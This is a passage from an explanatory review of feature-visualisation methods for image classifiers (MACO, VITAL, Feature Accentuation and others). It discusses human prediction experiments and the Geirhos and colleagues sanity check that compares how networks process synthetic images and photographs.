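$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a_u(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})))\big],\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big]$$

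where the second average runs over the photographs. The search cannot increase the total amount of fine detail, so it needs no penalty $\lambda R(x)$ and only two kinds of random transformation. It also has half as many numbers to adjust.

An image with natural magnitudes but random phases looks something like a picture of clouds, so natural magnitudes alone do not make an image natural. MACO removes one common difference between synthetic images and photographs, but the phases can still form scenes that no camera would capture.

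The method also includes an optional mask. While adjusting the image, the computer records how strongly each pixel affects the activation. It then makes the areas with little effect transparent so that viewers can concentrate on the rest.

Fel and colleagues first tested the images on networks rather than people. They made images for the output classes of one network and checked whether six other classifiers recognised them. For images made with a modern ResNet, for example, VGG16 recognised the right class in 90% of the MACO images but only 20% of those from the older method. But these classifiers had also learned from photographs, so the MACO images may have scored higher because they contained more of the right features or because they presented the same features in a more familiar way.

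### Did MACO help people predict?

Fel and colleagues ran an online occlusion task to test whether the images helped people. Each participant saw a grid of four feature visualisations for one unit beside the two patched copies of a photograph, and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more strongly.

The units were 19 output classes, including broccoli, llama, cowboy boot and hot dog, in each of three networks, which were VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, so each person did 57 trials. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One saw images from the older method, one saw MACO images with the mask, one saw MACO images without the mask, and one saw no visualisations. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than guessing, which left 174.

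In one copy of the photograph, the patch covered the area that mattered most to the unit. In the original version of this task, the second patch goes wherever covering the image leaves the unit's activation highest. In the team's pilot of this version with 42 people, the second patch often landed on the background, and even people without visualisations chose correctly in 83% of trials. For the main experiment, the team moved it to another object or to a different part of the same object, which made it harder to choose correctly without visualisations.

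The researchers analysed the results with a logistic regression that allowed for differences between people and between classes. It gives effects in log-odds. The odds are the number of correct answers per wrong one, and an effect of 0.69 doubles them. The last column of the table converts the effects into percentages for a hypothetical control group that is correct 60% of the time. The figure of 0.26 for the older method was calculated from the reported differences between the other groups.

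| What people saw | Log-odds above control | Odds multiplied by | Score if the control group had 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Fourier method | 0.26 (not significant) | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |

MACO therefore helped people predict what a network responds to, and both versions of it helped significantly more than the older method. The researchers could not show that the older images helped. The transformer was the hardest network to predict, but letting the effect of the images differ between networks did not make the statistical model fit the data better.

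This is the clearest evidence that more natural-looking visualisations can improve predictions. The comparison was randomised, every group had the same networks and photographs, and the improvement was large enough to matter.

Still, MACO's images may have helped people through their content as well as their appearance. Fixing the magnitudes changes which image the search finds, and the new image may show different features. The mask is a slightly better test, because it hides unimportant areas without changing what the search found. If clutter were a serious obstacle, the mask should have helped. People did slightly worse with it, although the difference was not significant.

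The result may also not extend to units inside the network, because all 19 units tested were output classes with everyday names. A participant who recognised broccoli in the visualisation had a good idea of what to look for. Most inner units respond to things without a common name, such as a particular texture or part of a shape, and a more natural-looking image may help less if the viewer has no familiar object to recognise. No group saw photographs as reference images, so the experiment shows that MACO improved on the older method but not whether it helped as much as photographs would.

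### Newer methods

*VITAL* goes further than MACO by imitating the activation patterns of real photographs instead of maximising the unit's activation. For each channel, it sorts the activation values for the synthetic image and for a set of reference photographs, pairs them from highest to lowest, and adjusts the image to reduce the differences. If a pattern appears twice in a typical photograph, repeating it twenty times would produce too many high values, so the method discourages the repetition that is common in older visualisations.

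*VITAL* reports two studies with people, and only one measured prediction. In the larger study, 58 volunteers first rated how well an image matched the name of a class, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then rated how well images for inner units matched pieces of photographs that strongly activated those units. VITAL's images received far more high ratings than those from other methods in both parts. The ratings show which images people thought fitted best, but not whether people could predict anything from them. Images that look like photographs also have an advantage in this kind of rating, particularly in the second part.

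In the last part of this study, participants saw an image for an output class and described it in their own words. A language model measured how close each description was to the name of the class. VITAL scored higher than MACO and a method called DeepInversion. This is a useful measure of legibility because participants had to recognise the object without hints, but it does not measure how well they could predict the network's responses.

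The smaller, 42-person study described earlier did measure prediction, using an occlusion task. VITAL had only a small lead over MACO for inner units. People were also more confident with VITAL. Their average confidence was 2.43 on a scale up to 3, compared with 2.14 for MACO and 2.05 for the older Fourier method.

The same study tested four output classes of ResNet-50. *VITAL* also reports how often CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, recognised ResNet-50 output classes in their synthetic images. CLIP is no substitute for a person, but its score roughly measures how recognisable the images are. The table compares the two results.

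| Method | Class recognised by CLIP | People's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Older Fourier method | 7% | 90% |
| MACO | 13% | 93% |
| DeepInversion | 30% | 100% |
| VITAL | 67% | 100% |

CLIP recognised 69% of the real photographs, so by this measure the VITAL images were almost as recognisable as photographs. People's predictions improved much less, and were already 90% correct with images that CLIP could hardly recognise. Each percentage for people's predictions comes from about 42 answers, so the difference between 90% and 100% is only four answers.

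The small improvement may mean that people can use images that look quite unnatural, or that they hardly needed the images for this task. *VITAL* reports no group that worked without visualisations, but in the pilot by Fel and colleagues, people without them reached 83% when the patches were in unhelpful places. The test therefore left little room for a larger improvement, so the small one is poor evidence against the first explanation.

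*Feature Accentuation* takes a different route to a natural-looking image. The computer starts from a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever in it excites the unit. Without the random transformations, the objective is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;a(x)-\lambda\,\lVert h(x)-h(x_0)\rVert$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation and $h(x)$ stands for the activations in an early layer of the network. The second term keeps the new image close to the original photograph. If $\lambda$ is too small, unrelated patterns spread across the picture, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes. Comparing the images in an early layer works better than comparing their pixels, because the pixel comparison allows faint patterns to spread over the background.

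*Feature Accentuation* tested prediction directly, on 50 units in one layer of InceptionV1. For each unit, the researchers looked for a piece of a photograph that activated the unit strongly but was represented by the network very differently from the unit's top photograph. They then chose two more pieces that the network represented similarly to the first. Only one of these activated the unit, and participants had to pick it. One group saw the exaggerated version of the first piece, another saw the unit's top photograph, and a control group saw no explanation.

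Each group had just under 100 people. The control group was correct 50.3% of the time, the group with the top photograph 55.9% and the group with the exaggerated image 58.4%. The paper reports that the exaggerated images did better on average, with p = .021. But they beat the photograph by only 2.5 percentage points, and the standard error of each score was about 5 points. After the correction for guessing, people knew the answer in about 17% of trials with exaggerated images and 12% with the photograph.

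This result shows that a synthetic image can help at least as much as a photograph under some conditions, but these conditions were unfavourable to the photograph. Participants saw only one photograph instead of nine, and the researchers deliberately asked about cases that differed from it, whereas the exaggerated image came from a relevant case. No group saw ordinary feature visualisations, so the experiment can't show whether the natural look of the new images made any difference.

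### The cost of realism

One could make synthetic images look much more like photographs by using a learned image generator. This is a second network that has learned to turn a list of numbers $c$ into a realistic picture $G(c)$. The computer then searches for the numbers whose picture excites the unit most:

$$c^*=\arg\max_c\;a_u(G(c)),\qquad x^*=G(c^*)$$

Every image the search considers comes from the generator, so speckle is no longer a problem. But both networks now shape the image, and a viewer can't tell which of them produced which parts. For a unit that responds only to dogs' eyes, a generator trained on photographs will probably add the rest of the face, because it has rarely produced an eye without one. This brings back the ambiguity that optimisation was supposed to remove.

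For this reason, Fel and colleagues avoided learned generators when they designed MACO, and did not compare it with methods that use them. Such methods would do well on any measure of realism simply because the generator had learned to make realistic images. *VITAL* makes the same objection to generators.

Methods without a generator also take some of their realism from photographs, though in different amounts. MACO takes only the average strength of each wave. Because these averages are the same for every unit, they can make all the images look more natural but can't add details specific to one unit, such as a muzzle or a wheel.

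VITAL takes much more from real photographs. For an output class, it uses reference photographs from that class, and for an inner unit, it uses the pieces of photographs that activate the unit most. The resulting images may therefore include things that merely occur alongside what causes the response, such as the grass behind an animal. To reduce this problem for inner units, the method estimates how much each earlier activation contributes to the unit's response and gives less weight to those that contribute little.

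*VITAL* tested the effect of the reference photographs by adding 20 photographs from other classes to the set for each output class. The share of the resulting images that CLIP recognised fell from 67% to 47%, but the network under study still assigned almost 100% of them to the right class. People did better with VITAL's images than with older ones, but this may be because the images contain information from photographs that the older ones lacked, and not because they are easier to read.

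With feature accentuation, most of the realism comes from the starting photograph, which can mislead people in a different way. *Feature Accentuation* gives the example of an iguana photograph that strongly suppresses a network's output for "school bus". Exaggerating the photograph towards that output still changes it visibly, so a viewer might conclude that the network had found something like a school bus in the iguana. Conversely, a photograph that already excites a unit as much as possible will not change at all, even though the feature is clearly there. The paper proposes adding a map of where the unit responds, scaled against many other photographs so that an irrelevant picture can come out completely blank.

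Making an image more realistic can also reduce the activation it was supposed to maximise. Fel and colleagues tested this by removing parts of MACO one at a time. With the complete method, the average activation of a transformer's output units was 5.1. Without the mask, the random crops and the noise, it rose to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs of the class. These images aren't necessarily more useful to people, because the extra activation may come from detail that means nothing to them.

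This is a particular problem when people want to find mistakes in a network. A classifier may rely on a fine texture or an odd combination of patterns that no person would associate with the class. Both Fel and colleagues and *Feature Accentuation* acknowledge that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal such a feature. A method that removes the strange texture to make the image easier to read may also hide the mistake.

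## Second explanation: the images leave out context and variety

The second explanation is that synthetic images lack context (the scene in which a pattern usually appears) and variety (the range of forms that activate the same unit). They may therefore contain less of the information the task requires, so even someone who could easily read every one of them might do better with photographs.

Suppose a unit responds to car wheels. Its visualisation might show dark rings and spokes repeated across the picture, with no car or road. A participant then has to choose between a photograph of a street and one of a kitchen. Someone who recognises the wheels will choose the street, but someone who sees only rings may choose the kitchen because of its plates and wall clock. Nine photographs of cars would have prevented this mistake, even if the participant never noticed that the wheels mattered. Borowski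 and colleagues explain on their study's website that the task is really to choose the query image that looks more similar to the strongly activating references. A whole car gives a participant much more to compare than a ring does.

*Feature Visualization* gives an example of variety, a unit in a high layer of InceptionV1 that responds to many kinds of ball. If a single optimised image shows the surface of one kind, a participant may not realise that a ball with a different surface would also excite the unit. Optimisation tends to leave out this variety because runs that start from different noise often produce similar images. Borowski and colleagues mention the related criticism that a feature producing only 70% of the maximum activation may never appear.

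Stopping the optimisation early evidently doesn't produce these weaker forms of the feature. Borowski and colleagues stopped it once the image activated the unit about as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting images had much less colour contrast than ordinary visualisations, looked no more natural and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

Photographs can also lack variety. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that the nine photographs with the highest activation may show only one of several things a unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues spread their reference photographs over a longer stretch of the ranking, which probably made them more varied. But all of them came from the top 0.2% of the collection, so they did not show weaker responses either, and any advantage they gained from variety in this experiment came from variety of form.

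### One reference image or nine

Many publications show one feature visualisation per unit, some show several, and a few add images that activate the unit very weakly. Experiment II compared these formats by showing participants either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones. Photographs helped participants more than feature visualisations did in all four formats. The table shows the formats with the least and the most information.

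| Reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs | Lead of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating | 64–65% | 73% | 8–9 points |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72% | 91% | 19 points |

(The paper gives the score for a single synthetic image as 65% in its abstract and 64% in its main text.)

More images and contrasting images each tended to help with both photographs and synthetic images, but they helped more with photographs. After the correction for guessing, the additional images raised the share of trials in which people knew the answer from 46% to 82% with photographs, and from about 29% to 44% with synthetic images.

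One would expect this if synthetic images lack variety. Nine photographs of different cars all show wheels but differ in colour, angle and background, so a viewer can work out which part matters. Nine synthetic images of wheels may repeat much of what the first one showed.

Variety cannot explain the whole gap, though. A single photograph has no more variety than a single synthetic image, yet photographs led by eight or nine points when people saw only one image. Context could account for this part of the lead, but so could the first explanation or the photographs' resemblance to the queries. Variety could therefore explain only about half of the final gap, and this estimate is loose because the single-image scores have error margins of four to five points.

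The comparison also changed more than the number of images. The richest format added weakly activating images, which let people rule out the wrong query as well as recognise the right one. Ruling out the wrong query may be easier with photographs than with synthetic images. The researchers also used the diversity term only to generate several synthetic images, so the nine images were made slightly differently from the single one. If the term made some of the nine worse, it would have cancelled part of the benefit of seeing more images.

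Differences in the queries are unlikely to explain why scores were lower with one image. The sampling procedure used only the 40 most extreme photographs at each end for the single-image formats, compared with 200 for the other formats, so the single-image queries should have been at least as easy to tell apart as the others.

### Easy and difficult units

Borowski and colleagues also looked at individual units in Experiment I to see why some were easier than others. For the easiest units, all ten participants chose correctly with both kinds of image. The references for these units seemed to show clear object parts or shapes, and the strongly and weakly activating images differed in an obvious way, such as dogs versus humans, food versus cats, or round versus angular shapes. For other fairly easy units, participants could also use colour or texture.

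Not all the difficult cases support the second explanation. Two units, mentioned earlier, were each hard with only one kind of image, and the researchers' impression was that the reference images of that kind were too diverse. For the unit that was hard with synthetic images, they also could not identify any concept in those images, so they did not know what to compare with the queries.

Variety helps only if viewers can find something that the images share. Nine pictures of different balls make "ball" easier to guess, but nine pictures with no recognisable common element may confuse a viewer more than a single picture would. Some units may respond to a common element for which people have no concept, while others respond to several unrelated things.

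One unit in the third module illustrates two further difficulties that the analysis suggested. Its decisive feature seemed to be very small, probably eyes, and its reference images gave conflicting cues. The strongly activating synthetic images contained eyes and earthy colours, but the weakly activating ones seemed to contain eyes too, along with shapes like limbs. The correct query image was a frog, which has all of these. Even so, eight of the ten participants chose the frog when shown synthetic images, and nine did when shown photographs.

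Context should be especially useful when the decisive part of the image is small. A viewer who has seen nine animals expects another animal and doesn't need to find the eye. The scores for this unit don't show this effect, since eight and nine correct answers are practically the same.

The unit that responds to stripes, described under the first explanation, is a clearer case of missing information. Borowski and colleagues suspected that the diversity term had scrambled the direction of the lines in the unit's synthetic images. The term rewards images that activate different combinations of channels. Lines at different angles do this, so the optimisation could have satisfied the term by varying the angle, even though a viewer needs to know the angle.

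The evidence for these conditions is ten answers per unit and what the researchers noticed when they looked through the images afterwards, which they called impressions. The conditions are best read as hypotheses about why a unit is hard, and the frog unit was easy even though it meets two of them.

### Attempts to restore variety

The simplest remedy is the diversity term, which makes the visualisations of the ball unit show several types of ball. But the term only requires the images to differ, whether or not the differences are useful. *Feature Visualization* notes that one would like to see footballs clearly separated from golf balls and tennis balls, but the optimisation may make the images differ in unnatural ways. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same problem in their survey, noting that someone must decide how different the images should be and by what measure.

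The experiments also suggest that the term does not solve the problem. The researchers used it in both laboratory experiments and the online study, and photographs still helped more.

Another method maximises a second unit at the same time. Maximising a "bird" unit together with an "apron" unit gives a different picture of a bird than maximising it together with a "candles" unit. This adds variety, but the researcher chooses the context, which may have little to do with the scenes in which the unit usually responds.

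Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, take the variety from photographs instead. They call each type of image that excites a unit a facet. The "grocery store" output of a classifier, for example, has to respond to rows of fruit and also to the front of a shop seen from the car park. A single climb may try to draw both at once and produce fragments of each. Their method gives each facet its own image:

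1. The computer collects photographs for the unit. For an output class, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class. For an inner unit, they are the 1,000 validation photographs, or pieces of photographs, that activate it most.
2. It runs each photograph through the network and records the activations in one layer. For an output class, this is a late layer with 4,096 values.
3. It compresses these values to 50 numbers and then to a position on a two-dimensional map, where photographs that the network represents similarly lie close together.
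4. It divides the map into $k$ clusters, usually ten.
5. For each cluster $j$, it averages the 15 photographs $N_j$ nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. It starts the usual climb from this blurred average instead of from noise.

The starting image for cluster $j$ is therefore

$$x_0^{(j)}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{x\in N_j}x$$

The objective stays the same. Only the starting point changes, and with it the peak that the climb is likely to reach.

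The method produced clearly different images for the same unit. For "bell pepper", it produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers. For "movie theater", it produced images of the rows of seats inside and of the front of the building at night. Units in the two lowest layers had no noticeable facets, but from the third layer up the facets became increasingly different. The colours also looked more natural, probably because the blurred average supplied the general colour layout of a real scene.

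The number of facets depends on $k$, which the researcher sets by hand, so ten images do not show that a unit responds to ten kinds of thing. Nguyen and colleagues describe finding the true number as an open problem.

Some facets also disappear during the climb. When the computer started from a stuffed pepper, it drew a whole one. The paper gives three possible reasons. The two kinds of pepper may look so similar that the starting image had too little influence on the result. Whole peppers may be so common in the training photographs that most climbs lead to them. Or the network may never have learned to connect the stuffing with peppers. Only the last reason would be a fact about what the unit responds to, and a viewer can't tell from the image which reason applies.

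The problem is worse for inner units in the late layers. For one of them, optimisation produced something like a yellow dog whether it started from a photocopier or a truck. Another unit's image seemed to combine a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated this unit most also included whales and sharks, so it may respond to underwater scenes in general, or the clusters may have mixed several facets together. Two other methods of tracing the activation did not show which explanation was right.

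A year later, *Feature Visualization* judged that the approach had met with limited success. Nguyen and colleagues picked many of their examples by hand and did not test whether the images helped people predict anything. The method also needs the photographs it was meant to improve on, and someone who already has ten clusters of strongly activating photographs could look at one from each cluster instead.

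### When context helps and when it misleads

The developers of feature visualisation have tried to restore variety, but leaving out context is part of the method's purpose. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale by how strongly they push the image towards realism. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but produce images with less connection to real use. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic but may let those correlations in, and photographs lie at the far end of the scale. On this view, an image that shows a wheel without a car is a success, and a test that rewards people for recognising cars measures the wrong thing.

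The reply depends on a distinction between two ways in which context can be related to a unit. Let $B$ be some part of the context, such as the body of a car. It is predictive if photographs that contain it activate the unit more on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_u(x)\mid B]>\mathbb{E}[a_u(x)\mid \text{no } B]$$

It is causal in a given photograph if removing it, and changing nothing else, lowers the activation:

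$$a_u(x)>a_u(x_{-B})$$

where $x_{-B}$ is the same photograph without $B$. Zimmermann and colleagues rely on the same idea when they argue that understanding a cause means being able to predict the effect of an intervention. For a unit that responds only to wheels, the body of the car is predictive but not causal.

A short calculation shows how far merely predictive context can take someone in the standard task. Imagine a participant who wrongly believes that the wheel unit responds to whole cars. They choose the query with a car in it, and guess if both queries or neither contain one. Let $p$ be the share of strongly activating queries that show a car and $q$ the share of weakly activating ones. The expected score is

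$$p(1-q)+\tfrac12\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p-q)$$

If 90% of the strongly activating queries and 10% of the weakly activating ones show a car, this participant will score 90% while being wrong about the cause. If the two queries are instead copies of one photograph of a car, with a patch over the wheel in one and over the door in the other, both show a car, so $p=q$ and the score falls to 50%.

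Context therefore helps as long as new images have the same correlations as the references. That is a reasonable assumption when predicting which photographs in a similar collection will excite a unit. It fails when someone edits an image or uses the network on pictures from a different source. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a bird on a branch. Mistaking a unit that responds to branches for one that responds to birds may make no difference for ordinary photographs of birds in trees, but it will matter for a bird in flight.

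The reply is a good one for the standard task. Borowski and colleagues partly anticipated it, and answered that feature visualisations are meant to explain how a network responds to natural images, which is also what people need explained in practice. Both points can be right. A low score on the standard task shows that an image is less useful for predicting responses to ordinary photographs, but the image may still give a better idea of the cause. If it does, synthetic images should do better than photographs once the correlations are broken. Many researchers look at both kinds of image together. Zimmermann and colleagues included a mixed set in their occlusion task, hoping that each kind would supply what the other lacks.

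The reply is too strong if it means that context is never part of the cause. Networks can learn to use anything that regularly appears in their training photographs. Many training photographs for the class "fishing reel" show reels beside fish. When Nguyen and colleagues started the optimisation for this class from a photograph of a fish on grass, it added more fish instead of reels. Fish evidently increased the activation of the reel output, at least from that starting point. *VITAL* reports a similar case: the class "pineapple" depended partly on inner units that detect groups of fruit, because many training photographs show pineapples among other fruit.

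In such cases, the context both predicts the activation and helps cause it, so an image of a lone reel would omit part of what the network uses. Gradient ascent should in principle add the fish, since they raise the activation, but when it starts from noise it may reach a peak with reels and no fish. The viewer could not tell from the finished image that another peak exists.

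## Third explanation: the network handles optimised images differently

According to the third explanation, the patterns that excite a unit in a synthetic image may differ from those that excite it in photographs. Someone could then read a feature visualisation perfectly and still predict badly. The first two explanations are based on the assumption that both kinds of image excite the unit for much the same reasons, so that what a synthetic image shows is relevant to photographs even if it is hard to read or incomplete.

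This is possible because a network can usually produce the same activation in many ways. Suppose a unit in a high layer responds to dogs' eyes and gets its input from hundreds of channels in the layer below. When the network processes a photograph, the channels that matter might be those for dark circles and fur. The unit may also have small positive weights on dozens of other channels that photographs never activate together. Gradient ascent isn't limited to photographs, so it may activate these other channels together and raise the unit's activation mainly through them.

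### The gap in activation

The two kinds of image differ most obviously in how strongly they excite a unit. Borowski and colleagues' synthetic images nearly always activated a unit about ten times as strongly as their photographs did, even though the photographs were extreme cases too. If the strongest photograph for a unit gives an activation of 5, the feature visualisation might reach 50. All the unit's responses to photographs then fall in the bottom tenth of this range, while the visualisation shows what produces a response at the top.

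According to the argument from extremes, feature visualisations show how a unit behaves at activations far outside the range in which people need predictions. A pattern that raises the unit's activation from 5 to 50 may have little to do with why one photograph produces an activation of 1 and another produces 4.

A tenfold gap alone doesn't show that the network handles the two kinds of image differently, though, because the synthetic image may just contain more of what the unit responds to. If a dog's eyes excite the unit at a tenth of the positions in a photograph and the visualisation repeats them everywhere, the average activation can rise tenfold without a stronger response at any one position.

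The images from the shortened optimisation are better evidence. They activated units about as strongly as the photographs did but hardly showed any feature (see the second explanation). When a photograph activates a unit that strongly, people can often see what the unit might be responding to. So a unit can respond as strongly as it does to photographs without a pattern that people recognise.

This could happen in at least two ways. The faint image might contain a weak trace of the usual pattern at every position, which would add up to the same average as one clear example. Or it might contain slight changes that excite the unit in a way no photograph does. Only the second would support the third explanation, and we can't tell which is right from the activation alone. The team didn't show these images to participants, so it is also unclear whether people could have learned anything from them.

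Synthetic images do not always produce higher activations than photographs, either. *VITAL* compared synthetic images with the 50 photographs that most strongly activated each of 90 inner units of ResNet-50. Synthetic images made with the Fourier method produced the higher activation in only about 31% of comparisons, and those made with MACO in 26%. The settings may explain these low figures, since Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tuned theirs for each unit and got synthetic images that activated it at least as strongly as every photograph in the same type of network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that the gap in activation was smaller in an adversarially robust ResNet-50 than in an ordinary one. For some units in the robust network, a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the visualisation. The smaller gap might partly explain why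 people made better predictions from a robust network's visualisations, but so might the clearer images.

A higher activation doesn't make an image more informative. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For the fusiform face area, a brain region known to respond to faces, repeated runs produced face-like images, but the image with the clearest face did not produce the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing images by eye instead of by activation. This is reasonable when scientists already know what a region responds to, but a researcher who picks the best-looking image for an unfamiliar unit may be picking the one that fits their expectations.

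### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that networks process visualisations differently from photographs. They reasoned that if a visualisation explains how a network recognises cats in photographs, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They call this a sanity check, meaning that a method should pass it, but passing doesn't prove the method reliable.

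They used the output units of InceptionV1, because each of these stands for a known class. For an inner unit, it would be less clear which photographs the visualisation ought to resemble. The procedure was as follows:

1. They randomly chose ten ImageNet classes and made ten visualisations for each with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.
2. They ran the visualisations and ImageNet's validation photographs through the network and recorded the activations in its 138 layers and sub-layers. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.
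3. In each layer, they calculated how similar the activations were for pairs of images. The pairs were two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, or a visualisation and a photograph of its class.
4. They averaged the similarities for each kind of pair and rescaled them.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest for each of the two images, then measures how well the rankings agree. A value of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no relationship. Only the order counts, so multiplying all of an image's activations by ten would not change the result. The check therefore does not measure the gap in strength.

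The raw correlations are hard to interpret, since any two images will have something in common in some layers. The researchers therefore rescaled them using the two kinds of photograph pair. Let $s_\ell$ be the average similarity in layer $\ell$ between photographs of the same class, $d_\ell$ the similarity between photographs of different classes, and $v_\ell$ the similarity between visualisations and photographs of their class. The score is

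$$\frac{v_\ell-d_\ell}{s_\ell-d_\ell}$$

A score of 1 means a visualisation of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. For example, if the similarity were 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.21 between visualisations and photographs of the same class, the score would be 0.1.

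The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, visualisations of a class were about as unlike photographs of that class as photographs of other classes were. The score rose only in the last third, where some rise is expected because the optimisation directly increases the activation of the class unit at the end of the network.

The scores were low in both the earliest and the middle layers. Low scores in the earliest layers are not surprising, because these layers respond to edges and colours, and a visualisation could show the right object in the wrong colours. The middle layers respond to textures and more complex patterns. Geirhos and colleagues argue that these layers should respond similarly to a visualisation of a class and to photographs of it, and conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

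### How much the sanity check shows

The result held under two other similarity measures. The team also tested whether any unfamiliar image would score low, using new baselines from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, which contains none of ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of subject or source is therefore not enough to explain the low scores. But visualisations may differ from ImageNet photographs much more than either collection does.

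A more serious problem is that the comparison depends on where things are in an image as well as what they are. It uses every value in a layer (up to 802,816), and most layers have a separate value for each position in each channel. A visualisation that repeats a dog's eyes across the whole picture activates the eye channels in places where a photograph has grass or sky. This lowers the correlation even if the network detects the eyes in the same way in both images. Two photographs of dogs also differ in layout, but usually less. One could average each channel over its positions before comparing images, which would also be closer to how the main experiments defined a unit's activation. Geirhos and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from layout.

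The check also favours images that include the usual context. A visualisation that shows a wheel without the car will activate fewer of the channels that photographs of cars activate, so it will score lower, even though the purpose was to leave out the car. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that a unit for grass could have a visualisation showing realistic cows on grass, which would pass the check but still mislead people about the unit. Missing context probably can't explain scores close to 0, however, because an image that contained the decisive feature in a natural form should resemble photographs of its class at least somewhat more than photographs of other classes do.

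Finally, the check covers ten output units of one network and one visualisation method. The main experiments tested people on inner units, many of them in the layers where the output units' visualisations scored near 0. The check did not test whether the inner units' own visualisations are equally unnatural. They may be less so, because a visualisation for a unit in the middle of the network passes through half as many layers, and the optimisation acts on those layers more directly.

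### Evidence from other networks

*VITAL* provides some evidence from newer networks, although it also concerns output classes. The researchers made three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured how often the network assigned them to the right class. With the Fourier method, ResNet-50 classified only 21% of its own visualisations correctly. ConvNeXt, the best of the five networks tested, classified 60% correctly, and the other three classified between 16% and 25% correctly. MACO did slightly better than the Fourier method in most of the networks.

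A network can fail to recognise an image optimised for one of its own classes, because the optimisation increases that class's score without holding down the other 999, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. An image can therefore excite the "Maltese dog" unit strongly and the "silky terrier" unit even more, as one of the MACO images did. The network ranked silky terrier first and coral reef second for that image. For photographs of a Maltese dog, it ranked another small dog, the Lhasa, second. The coral reef result suggests that the synthetic image contained something the network treats as unrelated to dogs.

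The researchers also mapped the activations in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five groups, one per breed, but the Fourier images for all five breeds landed on a single spot away from every photograph. This suggests that the network represented the five visualisations as more like each other than like the breeds they were supposed to show. The map doesn't show how far apart the photographs and the visualisations were, because maps of this kind keep similar images close together but distort larger distances. In InceptionV1, unlike in ResNet-50, visualisations had begun to resemble photographs of their class by the last layers.

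These results help separate the third explanation from the first, because an image can be natural to the network without being easy for people to read. DeepInversion optimises the class score while matching some statistics of the network's activations on real images. ResNet-50 classified all the DeepInversion images correctly, and they landed in the right groups on the map, but the researchers found it hard to see a dog in them. Conversely, the researchers found larger versions of the Fourier and MACO images easier to read, but ResNet-50 classified only 2% to 3% of these correctly.

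The small experiment on four output classes, described under the first explanation, offers a hint that people's predictions depend more on how natural the images are to the network than on how easy they are to read. People did slightly better with MACO than with the Fourier method, and best with DeepInversion and VITAL. ResNet-50's accuracy on the images follows the same pattern, at 21% for the Fourier method, 29% for MACO and 100% or almost 100% for the other two. CLIP's recognition rates, which are closer to a measure of readability, fit less well, because they were much higher for VITAL than for DeepInversion, while people did equally well with both. But people made no mistakes with either method, so the test could not show whether one was better than the other. The experiment was also too small to establish which factor matters more, but the pattern is a reason to run a larger one.

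*Feature Accentuation* repeated the sanity check with a different measure of correlation. Ordinary visualisations failed again, but the paper's own exaggerated photographs passed easily. On average, the exaggerated photographs resembled photographs of their class more than those photographs resembled each other. This is partly because the method penalises moving away from the original photograph. With no penalty, the images drifted towards ordinary visualisations. With a very strong one, they stayed natural in the early layers but became less typical of the class in the later ones. Optimised images therefore don't have to fail the check, but the paper's experiment with people could not show whether passing it makes them more useful.

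### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

All of this evidence concerns particular methods, so a better method might avoid the problems. Geirhos and colleagues also make a mathematical argument that would apply even if the optimisation worked perfectly.

A unit computes a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, its activation. Perfect feature visualisations would give a person the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. The question is how much the person could infer from this about the activation for any other image.

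A simple case shows the difficulty. Let $x$ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how clearly a wheel is visible, and compare two units:

$$f(x)=x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=x^{20}$$

Both units have their lowest activation, 0, when there is no wheel and their highest, 1, when the wheel is perfectly clear, so their visualisations would be identical. But when $x$ is 0.9, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is about 0.12. Someone who had seen only the extremes could not tell that the first unit responds to almost any wheel and the second to almost none.

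Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Let $D(x)$ be the person's prediction for image $x$, made by any rule they like from the four pieces of information. Then for every function $f$, there is another function $f'$ with exactly the same extremes for which

$$\max_x\,|f'(x)-D(x)|\;\geq\;\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

There is always a possible unit with the same visualisations for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the unit's range on at least one image. A person could guarantee an error no larger than half the range without seeing the visualisations, by always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, so in the worst case the visualisations don't help.

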